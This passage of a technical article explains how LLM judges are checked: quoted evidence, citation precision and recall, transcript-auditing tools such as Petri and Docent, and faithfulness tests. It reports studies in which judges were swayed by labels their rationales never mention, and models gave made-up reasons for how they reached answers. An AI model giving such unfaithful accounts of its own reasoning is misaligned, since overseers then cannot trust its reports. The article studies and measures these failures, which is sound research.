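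The evidence appears before the final score but perhaps not before the decisions. In the published example, each decision comes before its quotation. If the judge generated them in that order, the quotation could only justify a decision the judge had already made.

Calibration corrects for judges that are stricter or more lenient than people. The program fits a regression that combines the trait scores with other signals, including the judge's confidence and, for essays, their length. It then maps the regression scores to human scores by rank. If a new essay's regression score is higher than 70% of those in the calibration set, the essay receives the score at the 70th percentile of the human scores. The example essay's trait scores of 4, 4, 3 and 3 average 3.5, and calibration gave it a 4, the same score the human rater gave.

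### How much the evidence step adds

Hong and colleagues tested RULERS on 7,421 argumentative student essays (ASAP 2.0), 1,038 summaries (SummHF), 1,979 essays by learners of English (DREsS) and 611 short texts generated from structured data (WebNLG). The judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1, which are all old models now. The researchers measured agreement with human scores by quadratic weighted kappa:

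QWK = 1 − Σ w_ij O_ij / Σ w_ij Q_ij, with w_ij = (i − j)² / (U − L)²

O_ij is how often the judge gives score i when people give score j, Q_ij is how often this would happen by chance, and L and U are the ends of the scale. An error of three levels counts nine times as much as an error of one level.

RULERS agreed with people more closely than all four simpler methods did in 14 of the 16 combinations of dataset and judge, the exceptions being the two Llama judges on summaries. On WebNLG, its lead with GPT-4o and Llama 70B was under 0.01, smaller than the standard errors. The next table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini, including a version of RULERS without quotations or checks on them.

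| Dataset | One overall score | Overall score, calibrated | RULERS without evidence | Full RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | 0.458 | 0.541 | 0.683 | 0.708 |
| SummHF | 0.328 | 0.366 | 0.374 | 0.398 |
| DREsS | 0.240 | 0.345 | 0.509 | 0.529 |
| WebNLG | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.561 | 0.614 |

Removing the evidence step lowered agreement by 0.02 to 0.05. The version without evidence has standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04, so if the two versions' errors were independent, none of the four differences would reach the usual threshold for significance. A small benefit from the step is still plausible, because agreement fell in all four comparisons and a paired comparison on the same texts might be more precise. On every dataset, removing the evidence step lowered agreement less than letting the judge reinterpret the rubric each time or not matching its scores to the human score distribution.

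The gap between RULERS and a single overall score is much larger, from 0.07 to 0.29, but it doesn't measure what evidence contributes. Calibrating the overall score closes a third of the gap on ASAP 2.0 and just over half on WebNLG. Even that comparison favours RULERS, because its calibration can use essay length and the judge's confidence, while the simpler method's calibration uses only the final score. If human markers tended to give longer essays higher marks, RULERS could gain from length alone.

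Calibration also needs enough human scores. With 100 examples instead of 200, RULERS scored 0.339 on the summaries, below the calibrated overall score's 0.374.

RULERS used 1,869 to 4,812 tokens per text with GPT-4o-mini, about 2.2 to 3.8 times as many as a prompt for one overall score. Scoring each trait in a separate call used even more, from 2,104 to 5,774 tokens. A developer who needs only scores might reasonably calibrate a prompt that uses fewer tokens instead. The extra tokens are easier to justify when someone will use the quotations to check or debug the results.

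### A prompt for the drug-trial summary

A prompt for judging the accuracy of short summaries could borrow the numbered sentences and fixed criteria from RULERS, but it should ask for quotations from the source. This one is an illustration and hasn't been tested:

> You will receive a source with numbered sentences and a summary of it. Judge only whether the summary is accurate. First, list every factual claim in the summary. For each claim, copy the words from the source that bear on it most directly and give the sentence number, or write "none" if there are none. Then mark the claim as supported, imprecise, not mentioned or contradicted. If the source is labelled incomplete and the missing part could settle the claim, write "insufficient evidence" instead and don't score the summary. If no claim is marked "insufficient evidence", give the lowest score that applies. The score is 5 if the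 source supports every claim, 4 if a claim is imprecise, 3 if the source doesn't mention a claim, 2 if it contradicts one claim, and 1 if it contradicts more than one. Finally, name the claim that rules out the next higher score, and say why the next lower score doesn't apply.

A judge that followed these instructions correctly would produce this list for the drug-trial summary:

| Claim in the summary | Words from the source | Mark |
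|---|---|---|
| The trial had 240 patients | Sentence 1: "enrolled 240 patients" | Supported |
| It lasted 12 weeks | Sentence 1: "for 12 weeks" | Supported |
| Symptoms fell by 18% | Sentence 2: "reduced symptom scores by 18%" | Supported |
| The drug cut hospital admissions | Sentence 3: "did not differ between groups" | Contradicted |

The score is 2. The claim about admissions rules out a 3, and a 1 doesn't apply because the source contradicts only one claim. The judge would have to ignore most of the prompt to return assessment A ("could be more detailed"). It could still quote the number of patients, as in assessment C, but it would also have to address hospital admissions.

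The instruction to give the lowest applicable score matters because averaging can hide a contradicted claim. If a program averaged the marks as RULERS does, with 2 for each supported claim and 0 for the contradicted one, μ would be 6/8 = 0.75. On a scale from 1 to 5, that gives 1 + 0.75 × 4 = 4, the same score as in A and C. Calibration could not reliably correct this, because it receives the trait score, not the separate decisions.

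Now suppose a length limit has cut off the source's third sentence. A judge without the option of "insufficient evidence" would mark the claim about admissions as not mentioned and give the summary a 3. Given that option, the judge would withhold the score, but only if the program that shortened the source had labelled it incomplete.

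## Checking that quoted evidence exists and supports the claim

A judge that has to quote evidence may still misquote the text or quote something irrelevant. RULERS uses a program to catch misquotations, but the program can't tell whether the quoted words justify the judge's decision. A fuller check has five steps:

1. Split the rationale into separate claims, and add the verdict as the last one.
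2. Resolve each pointer, such as "sentence 3" or a message number, to the passage it names.
3. Normalise the quotation and the passage, for example by ignoring capitals and extra spaces, and look for the quotation in the passage.
4. Test whether the passage supports the claim, and then whether the claims that passed support the verdict.
5. Report the share of claims that passed, and the step at which each of the others failed.

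Steps 1 and 4 usually need a language model, while an ordinary program can do the rest. A model could also do the whole job. *CryptoAnalystBench* (2026) reprints a prompt in which a model lists every claim, notes what the cited source says about it or writes "NOT FOUND", and labels the citation as correct or incorrect. But the check for misquotation then depends on the model copying text accurately, a risk that a program avoids by comparing the two strings directly.

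### Matching the quotation

Exact matching accepts a quotation only if the same characters appear in the passage. Some normalisation is necessary, since a judge may change curly quotation marks to straight ones or lose a line break. Too much causes errors, because a program that strips all punctuation can't distinguish 1.8% from 18%. One solution is to start with the strictest test. *Document review & citations, end to end*, the documentation for the contract-review product LQ.AI, describes a program that first looks for a byte-for-byte match, passes any citation without one to later stages, and discards those that fail every stage.

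Approximate matching tolerates small differences. A common measure of similarity between a quotation q and a passage t is

1 − d / max(|q|, |t|)

where d is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other, and |q| and |t| are their lengths in characters. This works badly on short quotations, as some invented misquotations from the drug-trial example show:

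| Judge's quotation | Actual words | d | Similarity | Meaning changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reduced symptom scores by 81%" | "reduced symptom scores by 18%" | 2 | 0.93 | Yes |
| "did differ between groups" | "did not differ between groups" | 4 | 0.86 | Yes |
| "between the groups" | "between groups" | 4 | 0.78 | No |
| "halved hospital admissions" | "cut hospital admissions" | 6 | 0.77 | Yes |

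With a threshold of 0.8, the program would accept the wrong number and the missing "not" but reject the harmless "the". No threshold accepts only the harmless misquotation, but a developer can at least use labelled examples to choose one. *CiteCheck* (2026) does this for a model's scores of whether references are correct. It used 190 citations to choose two cut-offs that separate exact matches, minor errors and major errors, then tested them on another 792.

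It is safer to use approximate matching only to find the passage the judge probably meant. The program can then replace the judge's version with the passage's actual words before the support test, and reject any quotation that changes a number or a negation.

Ellipses can mislead even when every quoted word is genuine. From the trial report, a judge could quote "The drug reduced … hospital admissions", which joins the start of the second sentence to the start of the third. A program can catch this by requiring all the fragments to come from one sentence, in order. But "Hospital admissions did … differ between groups", which leaves out "not", passes that test, so the support test should use the whole sentence.

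A judge may also put quotation marks around a paraphrase. If it writes that the source reports "no difference in hospital admissions" but the source says this in other words, exact matching fails although the claim is true. The program should record a misquotation, but it can still test the claim for support as an ordinary statement. The prompt in *CryptoAnalystBench* similarly allows claims that the model can derive from the cited sources, as well as claims that appear in them directly.

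A quotation can also be exact but out of context. Suppose the trial report had mentioned an earlier press release's claim that "the drug cut hospital admissions". A judge could quote those words as if they were a finding of the trial. The support test therefore has to include the surrounding text and who made the statement. *FindLink* (Wei, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a system for assessing findings in cancer research, labels each statement as an observation from the source, an author's claim or a candidate idea. A statement in which an author proposes a mechanism is evidence only that the author proposed it.

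Checks on whether a reference exists can be very accurate. *GhostCite* (2026) reports an automatic check that classified about half of 331,809 references produced by language models as fabricated. When 400 references from each class were checked manually, all of those classified as real were real, and 392 of those classified as invalid were fabricated. Finding a quotation in a document the program already has should be easier than finding a publication in a database. Neither check shows whether the quoted or cited text supports the claim.

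### Testing whether the passage supports the claim

Wei and colleagues' prompt for an LLM judge includes the rule "A valid identifier alone does not prove support." A program in their system checks that every identifier refers to a real passage, but they state that it does not assess whether the passage entails the conclusion.

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer et al., 2026) gives an example of a real, relevant source that fails to support a claim. The claim is that a Taylor series is a finite sum, but it cites a calculus textbook that defines Taylor series as infinite sums.

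Such errors are common when language models cite sources. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on research reports. For the strongest models, more than 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the sources were relevant, but only 39% to 77% of the cited claims were factually accurate. LLM judges calibrated by human review assessed the citations, so the figures include the judges' own errors. The study tested reports, not rationales, but rationales with citations are similar.

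The usual way to test support is an entailment check, in which a model decides whether the claim follows from the passage. The check is more useful with more than two possible answers. Wei and colleagues use "supported", "refuted", "partial" and "not established", which keeps a contradiction separate from a lack of evidence. The trial report refutes the claim that admissions fell, but it neither supports nor refutes a claim about side effects.

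Current models are only moderately good at checking whether a source supports a claim. Leung and colleagues had eight models assess 624 pairs of claims and cited web pages, many with planted errors. Only 18.4% of the claims were supported. The table gives four of the models' F1 scores for identifying supported claims. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's F1 scores, kappa values and share of supported claims, so rounding could shift them by a point or two.

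| Model | F1 | Unsupported claims accepted | Supported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.750 | 3% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.724 | 10% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.671 | 14% | 18% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.649 | 2% | 47% |

The 95% intervals for the F1 scores of all eight models overlap, so the test can't show which is best. Opus cost about 27 times as much per decision as Flash Lite, so an expensive model may not be worth the money. The models differ more clearly in the types of error they make than in their F1 scores. GPT-OSS-120B rejected almost half of the supported claims but accepted very few unsupported ones, while GPT-5.4-mini was much more lenient.

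As with the filters for vague assessments, a larger share of the rejections would be wrong if most claims were sound. Suppose a judge makes 1,000 claims and the cited passages support 900 of them. At the rates in the table, Opus would catch 97 of the 100 unsupported claims but also reject 288 supported ones, so three quarters of its rejections would be wrong. GPT-5.4-mini would catch 86 and wrongly reject 162. The real rates may be better, because Leung and colleagues designed their test to be difficult and a rationale often cites one sentence instead of a whole web page. A developer should still measure how often the checker misses unsupported claims and rejects supported ones before using it to discard assessments automatically.

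The labels in this test are somewhat uncertain. Six models, including Opus, labelled every pair, and a human reviewer then checked all the labels. For 115 of the 624 pairs, the models disagreed on whether the source supported the claim. On those pairs, each model matched the reviewer's final decision only 43% to 67% of the time, so an entailment check is least reliable on disputed claims, where a second opinion would be most useful.

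Testing each claim separately can also miss an unsupported conclusion. Wei and colleagues describe three findings: a compound lowers a protein in cells, the protein is associated with more severe disease, and inhibiting the protein helps mice under a particular condition. Even if a source supports each finding, the three together may not show that the compound would treat the disease.

The results suggest that finding the right evidence and judging what it establishes are different skills. One version of the system identified the relevant findings but didn't plan how they fitted together. It matched the full system at finding the evidence (F1 scores of 88.1 and 87.7 out of 100), but scored 60.7 to the full system's 78.4 at deciding whether the evidence was sufficient. The test covers only one field of medicine, and a program derived some of the correct answers. A judge's verdict poses the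 same problem because it is a conclusion from several claims.

### When the cited text is not at hand

A judge may cite a document that the checker hasn't received. In *CiteGuard*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2025) first asked GPT-4o whether a paper was the right citation for a passage from a computer science article. GPT-4o never accepted a wrong paper, but it recognised only 16% to 17% of the right ones from their abstracts and 36% to 38% from their full text. A checker like this would make many sound citations look unsupported.

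CiteGuard lets a model search a database of papers by title and abstract, search for a phrase in the full text of many papers at once, or search within a single paper. If the passage is unclear, the model can also request the three sentences on either side. On 130 passages with a missing citation, CiteGuard with GPT-4o found the original reference 45% of the time, compared with 35% for an earlier system with fewer kinds of search. With DeepSeek-R1 it reached 68%, close to the human result of 69%.

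This tests finding a suitable source rather than checking a quotation. It also undercounts successes, because another paper can support the same claim. The advantage over the earlier system was much smaller on new passages from biomedicine, physics, mathematics and longer computer science texts (42.6% compared with 39.6%, using another model). But the search tools would suit a quotation check well. When Choi and colleagues had the model read whole papers instead of searching inside them, accuracy rose by only 3 percentage points and the number of tokens doubled.

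If a search doesn't find the paper a judge cites, the checker should report the claim as unverified rather than the evidence as invented, because the paper may be missing from the database. The checker should also confirm that it has found the right document, since checking against the wrong one can cause more false alarms than having no document.

### Citation precision and recall

The share of claims that pass can hide two different problems. Citation precision is the share of cited passages that support the claims they accompany:

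precision = supporting citations / all citations

Citation recall is the share of claims that have support:

recall = supported claims / all claims that need support

Suppose a judge writes this rationale for the drug-trial summary:

| Claim in the rationale | Quotation from the source | Supports the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| The number of patients is right | "enrolled 240 patients" | Yes |
| The duration is right | "for 12 weeks" | Yes |
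| The effect on symptoms is right | None | – |
| The claim about admissions is wrong | "reduced symptom scores by 18%" | No |

Two of the three quotations support their claims, so precision is 67%. Two of the four claims have support, so recall is 50%. Deleting the irrelevant quotation would raise precision to 100% and leave recall at 50%. A judge that quotes only when its confidence is high will have high precision, so a developer who reports precision alone can miss a mostly unsupported rationale.

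The exact definitions affect the result. In *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), a test of generated research reports, a citation counts as precise if it supports at least one claim in its sentence, but a sentence counts as covered only if its sources support every claim in it. Sources cited in nearby sentences also count toward coverage. Under that rule, the quotation about symptoms in the rationale above would support the third claim although it is attached to the fourth, and recall would rise to 75%. The rule is reasonable for a long report in which one citation serves a whole paragraph, but in a short rationale it would hide that the judge attached the quotation to the wrong claim.

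The developer also has to decide which claims need support. A claim like "The summary is easy to read" would lower recall, although no short quotation could prove it, so RULERS has a separate evidence type for such criteria. *CryptoAnalystBench* has a label for claims that need no citation. A judge shouldn't apply that label to its own claims, because it could exempt every claim it failed to support.

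Research on human peer review used the idea behind citation recall before LLM judges became common. In *Automatic Analysis of Substantiation in Scientific Peer Reviews* (2023), Guo and colleagues had annotators mark pairs of claims and evidence to measure how many of a reviewer's criticisms came with reasons. The evidence was another part of the same review, such as an explanation or example. A review could count as well substantiated even if its evidence misrepresented the paper, so a modern check also has to compare the evidence with the item being judged.

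### The four assessments

The check gives a different result for each of the four assessments of the drug-trial summary:

| Assessment | Do the quotations match? | Do the passages support the claims? | Do the claims support the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: could be more detailed, 4/5 | There are none | No passage cited | No |
| B: "halved" has no basis, 2/5 | No | Not tested | Not tested |
| C: "240 patients" matches, 4/5 | Yes | Yes | No |
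| D: admissions "did not differ", 2/5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A has no citations, so its recall is zero and its precision is undefined. A program that counts undefined precision as perfect would give A full marks for precision.

B fails because "halved hospital admissions" appears in neither text. If the program replaced the quotation with the summary's actual words, "cut hospital admissions", the corrected claim would be true and would justify the 2. A developer may want to keep the repaired assessment but should still record that the judge misquoted the summary.

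C has perfect precision, and perfect recall if its statement about the patients is the only claim counted. The program must search the summary for C's quotation, "trial of 240 patients", because the source's wording is "enrolled 240 patients". C fails only when the checker tests whether the number of patients justifies a score of 4 under the rubric.

One contradiction is enough to justify D's score, but high scores are harder to support. A 5 is a claim about the whole summary, so the checker has to confirm that the judge considered every statement in it. The checker can do this with a list of the summary's claims, like the one in this example's prompt.

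### Claims about omissions

If a judge writes that a summary "does not mention hospital admissions", a matching program can't verify the claim because there is no quote to match. Such claims are especially worth checking, since judges had trouble detecting omissions in clinical notes.

To find out whether a summary leaves something out, the checker can use a list of required content, in which each entry points to the source sentence that contains it. For the drug trial, the list might include the number of patients, the duration, and the effects on symptoms and hospital admissions. An entailment check can then test whether the summary contains each entry.

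Suppose a different summary reads, "In a 12-week trial of 240 patients, the drug reduced symptoms by 18%," and the judge objects that it leaves out the result on hospital admissions. The objection passes because that result is on the list and in the third sentence of the source, but not in the summary. An objection about a missing dose would fail because the source gives no dose. If the judge names something that is in the source but not on the list, the checker should send the objection to a person, because the list may be incomplete.

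The list also shows which omissions the judge missed. If a summary lacks two required entries and the judge mentions one, it has found half the omissions. Quotation matching can't measure this because it tests only what the judge wrote.

A reference answer can serve as the list of requested content, but it shouldn't also serve as evidence, because the judge may then flag correct sentences that the reference lacks. In Wei and colleagues' prompt, the judge uses the reference only to identify requested content and omissions, and checks accuracy against the supplied evidence. Under this prompt, a response that lacks a major required part can't get a 5.

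The judge's average scores for 12 systems correlated closely with human scores on the same 24 questions (0.958), although it gave one system 2.25 out of 5 while people gave it 3.48. The judge gives only one overall score, so these results don't show how well it detects omissions.

### Tools that verify quotations or link to transcripts

GopherCite, a 2022 question-answering system, was an early example of training with quoted evidence. As Leung and colleagues describe it, a separate model decided whether each quoted passage supported the claim, and its decisions served as the reward. In 2024 Khan and colleagues used verified quotations in debates between two language models. The judge couldn't read the story being debated, so a program marked the quotations that appeared in it word for word. A debater could still choose a genuine but misleading quotation, so the judge had to decide what each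 one proved.

Petri, created by Anthropic and now developed by the nonprofit Meridian Labs, uses one model to probe another and a third to judge the resulting transcript. According to Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results*, the judge scores each type of behaviour from 1 to 10 and cites numbered messages in its justifications, so readers can find the relevant part of the transcript. The page does not describe any automatic check that the cited messages support the justification.

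Petri's judge writes a justification only for scores above 1. On most of its scales a higher score is worse, so a 1 usually means the judge found essentially nothing wrong. If the judge overlooked an incident, there is no justification to check, and a reviewer can catch the mistake only by sampling transcripts with low scores.

Inspect Scout, another tool for analysing transcripts, works in a similar way. Under the default prompt in Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner*, the model must include message numbers in its explanation, and a program converts them into links to the original messages. This covers the second step of the check, resolving pointers, but a message can be long and the prompt doesn't require a quotation. Scout can also search for exact text without a language model, according to documentation from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). A developer could probably adapt this search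 to match quotations.

Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, has a setting that makes the judge cite specific passages. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* explains that a judge can receive just part of a transcript, such as the last five messages, and that the messages keep their original numbers. Citations therefore still point to the right place in the full transcript. But a valid citation to the last five messages doesn't rule out earlier messages that contradict the judge.

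Scout can wrongly report an omission when a transcript is too long for one prompt. Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools* describes how Scout splits the transcript into segments, scans each one separately and combines the answers. One option returns "yes" if the answer for any segment is "yes". Suppose the question is whether the model failed to warn a user, and the warning is in the second of three segments. The judge could correctly find no warning in the first and third, and the combined answer would wrongly be that the model gave none. The developer can avoid this error by asking whether each segment contains a warning, and reporting an omission only if none does.

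## Testing whether the stated reasons produced the verdict

Assessment D quotes "did not differ between groups" against the summary's claim about hospital admissions. It passes every step of the quotation check but may still be unfaithful. A label such as "written by a small model" might have led the judge to choose a low score first and then look for a fault. The judge would then have found the false claim and written the same rationale.

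Even when a judge writes its rationale before its score, the stated reasons may not have produced the verdict, since the model may already be likely to give a particular verdict before it writes any reasons. Testing faithfulness therefore requires changing something, such as the label or the source, and having the judge assess the item again.

Asking the judge what influenced it is a poor substitute. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three open models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They inserted a sentence into each model's private reasoning telling it to leave out an item it almost always included, such as Einstein. The share of lists with that item fell by 56 to 93 percentage points, so written reasoning can influence an answer.

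The researchers then asked the models why the item was missing. The models' explanations cited the inserted reason 14% to 71% of the time when it was plausible, but only 1% to 18% of the time when it was a declaration of hatred for humans. The other explanations gave made-up reasons, such as diversity of fields. These models were making lists, but a judge's account of its own verdict may be just as unreliable.

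### Changing an irrelevant cue

One kind of test changes something that shouldn't matter, such as a label, and leaves the texts alone. If X is the texts, C is the cue and r is the verdict, a judge that ignores the cue satisfies

Pr(r | X, C) = Pr(r | X)

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) call this property cue invariance. They also require that the rationale not change with the cue.

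*The Silent Judge* tested it on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. Below each pair, the researchers added sentences such as "Response 1 was written by a human author." They then swapped the labels and measured how much this changed how often the judge picked the first text. For example, GPT-4o picked the first answer 72% of the time when the labels dated it to 2025 and the other to 1950, but 42% of the time when the dates were swapped, a shift of 30 points.

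| Preferred label, compared with the other label | GPT-4o, answers | Gemini, answers | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, compared with 1950 | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Human, compared with unknown source | 7 | 3 | 14 | 6 |
| Human, compared with LLM | 4 | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| LLM, compared with unknown source | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Expert, compared with unknown source | 18 | – | – | – |

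Not one rationale mentioned a label. The judges explained their choices by qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

The smallest shifts could easily be chance. A shift of 4 points may come from just four changed verdicts, and four changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight. The large shifts are more convincing and may understate the effect, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

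A date can be relevant, though. A 1950 answer to a factual question might well be out of date, and a judge could reasonably take that into account, in which case a faithful rationale would have to mention the date. But the prompt asked only for a brief explanation of why the response was better, considering correctness and clarity, which gave the judges little reason to mention labels. The rationales were therefore incomplete, but not necessarily deceptive.

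A cue test can prove that a rationale leaves out something that influenced the verdict, but not that the rationale is faithful. If the verdict stays the same, the judge may have ignored the date but been swayed by length, tone or something else that nobody tested. A shift doesn't prove that the stated reasons had no influence, since a label may have changed only the close decisions.

### Removing the cited evidence

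The other kind of test changes something that should affect the verdict. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) introduced a standard way of doing this, along with seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. In one dataset, the task is to decide whether a treatment significantly increased, decreased or didn't affect an outcome in a clinical trial, which is also the disputed point in the drug-trial summary.

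To measure faithfulness, and not just whether people find a rationale convincing, DeYoung and colleagues look at how the probability of the model's original verdict changes when it sees only part of the input. If m(x) is that probability given the whole item x, and r is the cited passage, the two measures are

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) explains that a faithful rationale should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The term "sufficiency" is confusing because a value near zero means the rationale was enough on its own.

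Suppose a judge gives the drug-trial summary a 2 and cites the source's third sentence, on hospital admissions. With invented probabilities, the test might go like this:

| What the judge sees of the source | Probability of a 2 | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| All three sentences | 0.90 | – |
| Everything except the third sentence | 0.30 | 0.60 (comprehensiveness) |
| Only the third sentence | 0.85 | 0.05 (sufficiency) |
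| Everything except the first sentence | 0.88 | 0.02 (control) |

The last row is needed because removing any text might affect a model's output. *Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations* (2021) uses randomly chosen text as a baseline for the same reason. It also retrains the model on the shortened inputs to reduce the effect of the gaps, but a developer who uses another company's model as a judge usually can't do that.

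If removing the passage doesn't change the verdict, the judge may have ignored it, or the source may contain the same evidence twice. For example, if the trial report also had a table of admissions, removing the third sentence would change nothing, even if the judge had relied on it. If the verdict does change, it depended on the passage, but perhaps not in the way the rationale describes. A label could also have influenced the verdict. DeYoung and colleagues call the best way to measure faithfulness an open question.

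These measures are also hard to apply to judges that write reasons before a verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* examined 279 verdicts from gpt-oss-120b, an open model, and the probability of the chosen verdict was never below 0.99998, because the model's written reasoning had already determined the verdict. A developer would have to run such a judge many times with and without the passage and count how often it gives each verdict.

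Even then, some verdicts will change for no good reason. Two hosting services running gpt-oss-120b with the same prompt gave different verdicts on 22% of claims. So a developer first needs to know how often the judge's verdict changes on an unchanged item.

Replacing the evidence is often better than deleting it, because replacement leaves no gap in the text and the developer knows what the new verdict should be. If the third sentence of the trial report were changed to "Hospital admissions fell by 12% in the drug group", the summary would be accurate and should get a 5. A judge that still gave it a 2 could not have based the score on what that sentence said.

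In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) replaced the legal authority (such as a treaty article or precedent) that a model had to name when deciding a case. Seven open models named the right authority in 67% to 100% of their answers. In one test, the researchers asked about Article 3 (torture) instead of Article 8 (private life) in 30 human rights cases, without changing the facts. The verdict changed in 31% to 59% of answers, depending on the model. Just rewording the original question changed it in 14% to 23%, so part of the effect probably came from the wording.

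Sadhu and colleagues conclude that naming an authority is poor evidence that the verdict depends on it. These figures support that conclusion less strongly than they seem to, because an unchanged verdict can be correct. Half of the cases involved no violation of Article 8. If most of those also involved no violation of Article 3, a perfect model would change its verdict in only about half of the sample. Sadhu and colleagues recognise this and treat cases where the correct answers for the two articles differ as the cleaner test.

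In another of their tests, models chose which of five legal rulings matched an excerpt from a court decision. Replacing the name of the cited precedent with "Doe v. Roe" changed the choice at most 22% of the time. But a model could reasonably reach the same answer from the rest of the excerpt, which was unchanged.

### Overruling evidence that the judge listed itself

*Cherry-pick Override* also tests whether writing the evidence down changes the verdict, in the same experiment where judges overruled evidence they had listed themselves. The claims came from a fact-checking dataset, and the judges could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. The dataset labelled 150 of the claims "conflicting". The judges received the evidence that human annotators had collected, so they couldn't have missed one side because of a bad search.

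The normal prompt strongly favoured the mixed verdict, "conflicting". It listed four situations that called for this verdict, with instructions not to reduce such cases to "refuted", and included three examples. A panel of three older models still gave a one-sided verdict on 18.7% of the mixed claims, and four newer judges did so on 21% to 48%.

The researchers then tried two changes. The first was a neutral prompt that gave only a short definition of each verdict. In the second, the judge listed the evidence for and against the claim, then received that list along with the normal prompt and gave a verdict. The last column shows the number of one-way rulings in the second version where the judge had listed evidence for the other side.

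| Judge | One-way rulings, normal prompt | Neutral prompt | After listing evidence | Own list had opposing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% | 63% | 18% | 18 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 64% | 22% | 23 of 33 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 63% | 39% | 27 of 58 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21% | 59% | 25% | 13 of 37 |

Listing the evidence reduced one-way rulings for three of the four judges, so what a judge writes down seems to affect its verdict. One-way rulings increased for the fourth, Mistral, though that could be chance. But GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 had listed opposing evidence, typically two pieces, in about two thirds of their remaining one-way rulings, so those verdicts didn't follow from the full list.

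Some of the improvement came from a greater readiness to answer "conflicting". After listing the evidence, GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly gave that verdict on 20% of claims with one-sided evidence, up from 9%. It made 17 fewer one-way rulings on the mixed claims and 11 more false findings of conflict on the others. The normal prompt's detailed instructions seem to have a similar cost, since all four judges made fewer false findings of conflict with the neutral prompt. (The paper draws the opposite conclusion in one passage, but that contradicts its own account elsewhere.)

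The judges often recognised the conflict when asked about it directly. In a new conversation that didn't mention verdicts, the researchers asked whether the evidence supported both sides and required quotations for each. GPT-5.6 Terra recognised the conflict in 29 of the 44 claims on which it had ruled for one side, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. This shows that they could recognise the conflict, but not that they did so while deciding.

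Overruling the other side may also have been reasonable. For the claim "face masks cause hypoxia", the evidence refutes it for healthy people but adds a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for a long time. The dataset's label is "conflicting", and the panel answered "refuted", which many people would accept. When two reviewers tried to check the labels on 20 claims, there was no claim that both independently thought should stay "conflicting". The rates in the table therefore measure disagreement with the dataset, and some of the one-way rulings were probably right.

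### Five ways to label the same summaries

*Faithful or Fabricated?* tests cues more thoroughly and also tries a remedy. The judges were five small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each compared 1,000 pairs of summaries and could pick either one or call a tie. The labels said that a summary came from a language model or from older software that copies sentences out of the document. There were five conditions:

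- Blind: the judge sees no labels.
- Truth: the first summary has the language-model label and the second has the older-software label.
- Flip: the two labels trade places.
- Placebo: the labels look credible but carry no useful information.
- Reveal-after: the judge decides with flipped labels, then sees the corrected ones and can revise its verdict.

When the summaries actually came from different sources, the judges picked the language model's at least 97% of the time. That preference could reflect quality, so for most experiments Tapwal and colleagues used two versions from the same language model. This separates the effect of the label from that of quality, but it also makes one of the "true" labels false.

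Their main measures compare each labelled condition with the blind one. The first is the increase in the share of verdicts for the summary the label favours. Mistral 7B picked the first summary 550 times out of 1,000 without labels and every time with "true" labels, an increase of 45 percentage points. Another measure divides this increase by the total movement towards either summary or a tie. The result is 1 if all the movement follows the label, but it can be misleading when there is little movement. Qwen2.5 7B scored about 0.77 with the remedy, although its net movement towards the favoured summary was only 10 verdicts in 1,000.

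Two more measures concern rationales whose verdict stayed the same, and they are much less convincing. One is the distance between the rationales with and without labels,

(1 − cos) / 2

where cos is the cosine similarity of the two texts' numerical representations. The reported distances of 0.75 to 0.81 would require a cosine of −0.5 or lower, which is implausible for two explanations of the same choice. The other measures whether a rationale's wording is closer to a description of the favoured label or of the other one. The highest score was about 0.43, and a rationale that had nothing to do with the labels might score 0.5. The study is therefore better evidence about verdicts than about rationales.

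### Locking the notes before the verdict

The remedy is a prompt called Proof-Before-Preference, which is stricter than most evidence-first prompts:

1. The judge writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and quotes or points to the passages that support each note. It gives no verdict yet.
2. The notes are locked, and the judge gives each summary a score from 0 to 5 on every criterion, using only the notes.
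3. It adds up the scores, ranks the summaries and justifies the result from the notes.

In principle, the judge can no longer find new evidence to suit a preferred winner. Tapwal and colleagues compared this method with an ordinary prompt for a verdict and a short explanation, and with a structured prompt that names the same four criteria but doesn't lock anything.

The table gives the number of ties without labels and the share of verdicts that changed when the researchers corrected the flipped labels.

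| Judge | Ties per 1,000: ordinary | Structured | Locked | Changed after correction: ordinary | Structured | Locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 | 840 | 937 | 85% | 80% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 804 | 924 | 78% | 80% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 710 | 824 | 76% | 76% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 728 | 885 | 83% | 82% | 18% |
| Zephyr 7B | 0 | 735 | 897 | 82% | 80% | 15% |

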